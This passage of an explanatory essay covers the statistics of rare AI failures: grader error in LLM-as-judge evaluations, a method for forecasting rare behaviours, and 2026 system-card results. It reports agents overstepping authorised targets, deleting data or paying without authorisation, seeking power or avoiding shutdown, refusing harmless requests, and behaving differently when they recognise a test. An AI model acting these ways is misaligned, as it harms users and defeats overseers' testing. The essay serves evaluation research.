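*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the two rates from responses that people have also labelled. This works well for common failures but not for the rare failure above. A false-alarm rate of 1%, estimated from 1,000 acceptable responses, would have a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, and that error is 300 times the failure rate the analyst wants to measure.

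People could review all 10,000 flags and remove the false alarms, but this wouldn't recover the failures the grader missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of graders for AI agents that handle transactions, shows how many failures a grader can miss. If a grader catches only 20% of defects and raises no false alarms, a reported defect rate of 10% implies a true rate of 50%. If it reports no defects, the formula can't recover the true rate.

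*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of their task, counts violations that software can confirm and uses a model to judge the remaining runs. Suppose software confirms violations in 5% of runs and the judge flags 20% of the rest, for a total of 24%. If the judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 15% of acceptable runs, correcting for these errors lowers the total to about 11%. The benchmark reports the confirmed violations as a lower bound, so readers can see how much of the result depends on the judge.

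The same issue affects AILuminate's grades. Ghosh and colleagues consider grader error the largest source of uncertainty they have observed. They tuned the graders to miss few violations, which causes many false alarms. They argue these false alarms matter less for the grades because the reference system's score has the same bias. But false alarms make systems look more alike. Suppose a system's true violation rate is 0.2% and the reference's is 0.8%. If the graders also flag 2% of acceptable responses, the measured rates are 2.2% and 2.8%, and the system gets "Good" instead of "Very Good".

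AILuminate uses several graders, partly to avoid favouring models from any one company. ImpactBench uses GPT-5.6 Luna as its grader, which is also one of the ten models it tests. Luna and another OpenAI model, Terra, have the two highest scores, though this alone doesn't prove bias. In a small check, Luna agreed with the majority of human experts 83.3% of the time. That level of agreement may be enough to compare models that fail half the time, but it can't show that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 uses.

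### Forecasting from the riskiest test prompts

A test can yield more information if it measures how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this with the elicitation probability, the chance that a particular prompt produces the unwanted behaviour. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a prompt that gets an acceptable answer today may get a dangerous one later. The method works as follows:

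1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test prompt, either from repeated answers or from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which increases with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use.

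If the highest score expected among n prompts is ψ(n), the line is:

ln(1/n) = a × ψ(n) + b

In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one in 10,000. As powers of ten, these are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. Under the formula, each further tenfold increase in prompts shrinks the exponent by another third:

| Number of prompts | Probability for the riskiest prompt |
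|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |

A test that sent each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly find no failures, but the forecast is that some prompts in a larger deployment will produce the behaviour quite often.

Many small risks can also add up. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk separately.

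The main tests of the method used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information and several Claude models. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, the average error was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

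Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. A smaller test counted any answer containing a key word. In that test, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts. Other tests used multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts were fairly accurate there too, but a model's choice between two written options may differ from what it does as an agent.

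The method depends on the straight line continuing beyond the test data. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maximums, gives some reason to expect this, but ten points are few for a long extrapolation. The experiments covered deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the test. The paper reports no accuracy results for a million-fold increase, such as from 1,000 prompts to a billion.

The forecast also assumes that prompts in use come from the same source as those in the test. This is a bigger assumption for chatbots than for road perception, because some users keep adjusting a refused prompt until it works, whereas a mattress falls onto the road regardless of whether a detector can recognise it. A behaviour that is very rare in ordinary use could therefore be common among the people most likely to misuse the model. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this kind of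 change in prompts.

### What system cards from 2026 report

Developers usually publish a new model with a system card, which is longer than the model cards discussed earlier. The summary in Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 covers usage policy, user wellbeing, child safety and bias, and discusses single prompts and longer conversations separately. It also covers how often the model refuses harmless requests, the equivalent of a detector's false alarms. A safety score alone doesn't count these refusals, so a model that refused everything would score perfectly.

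For agents, the most concerning rare events are actions, such as deleting data or making an unauthorised payment. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that Astra was significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take such actions in realistic workplace tests, and that it responded more safely to difficult requests from real use.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which agents faced a difficult or impossible task. Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. This is clearly an improvement, but if there were only 50 trials, Astra's true rate could still be as high as 5.8%.

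The September 2026 system card also has results from a much larger simulation, based on more than 54,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given its coding agent, Codex. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Tasks from real work are probably closer to ordinary use than invented prompts, but an action that happens once in 100,000 tasks would still have only a 42% chance of appearing in 54,000. The strength of the comparison also depends on the number of flags, since a drop from 200 to 100 would be strong evidence of improvement but a drop from 10 to 5 could easily be chance.

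The forum post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that less serious flags were almost as common for Astra as for Sol. It contrasts the modest gains in realistic settings with the drops to 0% in some other tests, and concludes that training fixed particular failures but not their cause. The contrast is a good reason to read the results separately, but it doesn't prove this explanation, because a test of one obvious boundary may be easier to pass than thousands of varied tasks.

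OpenAI's card also lists evaluation awareness as a limitation, meaning that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. A pedestrian detector doesn't have this problem, because it produces the same boxes from the same sensor data on a test bench as on the road. An agent could pass any number of trials that it recognises as tests and still take a destructive action in real use, so more trials of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem.
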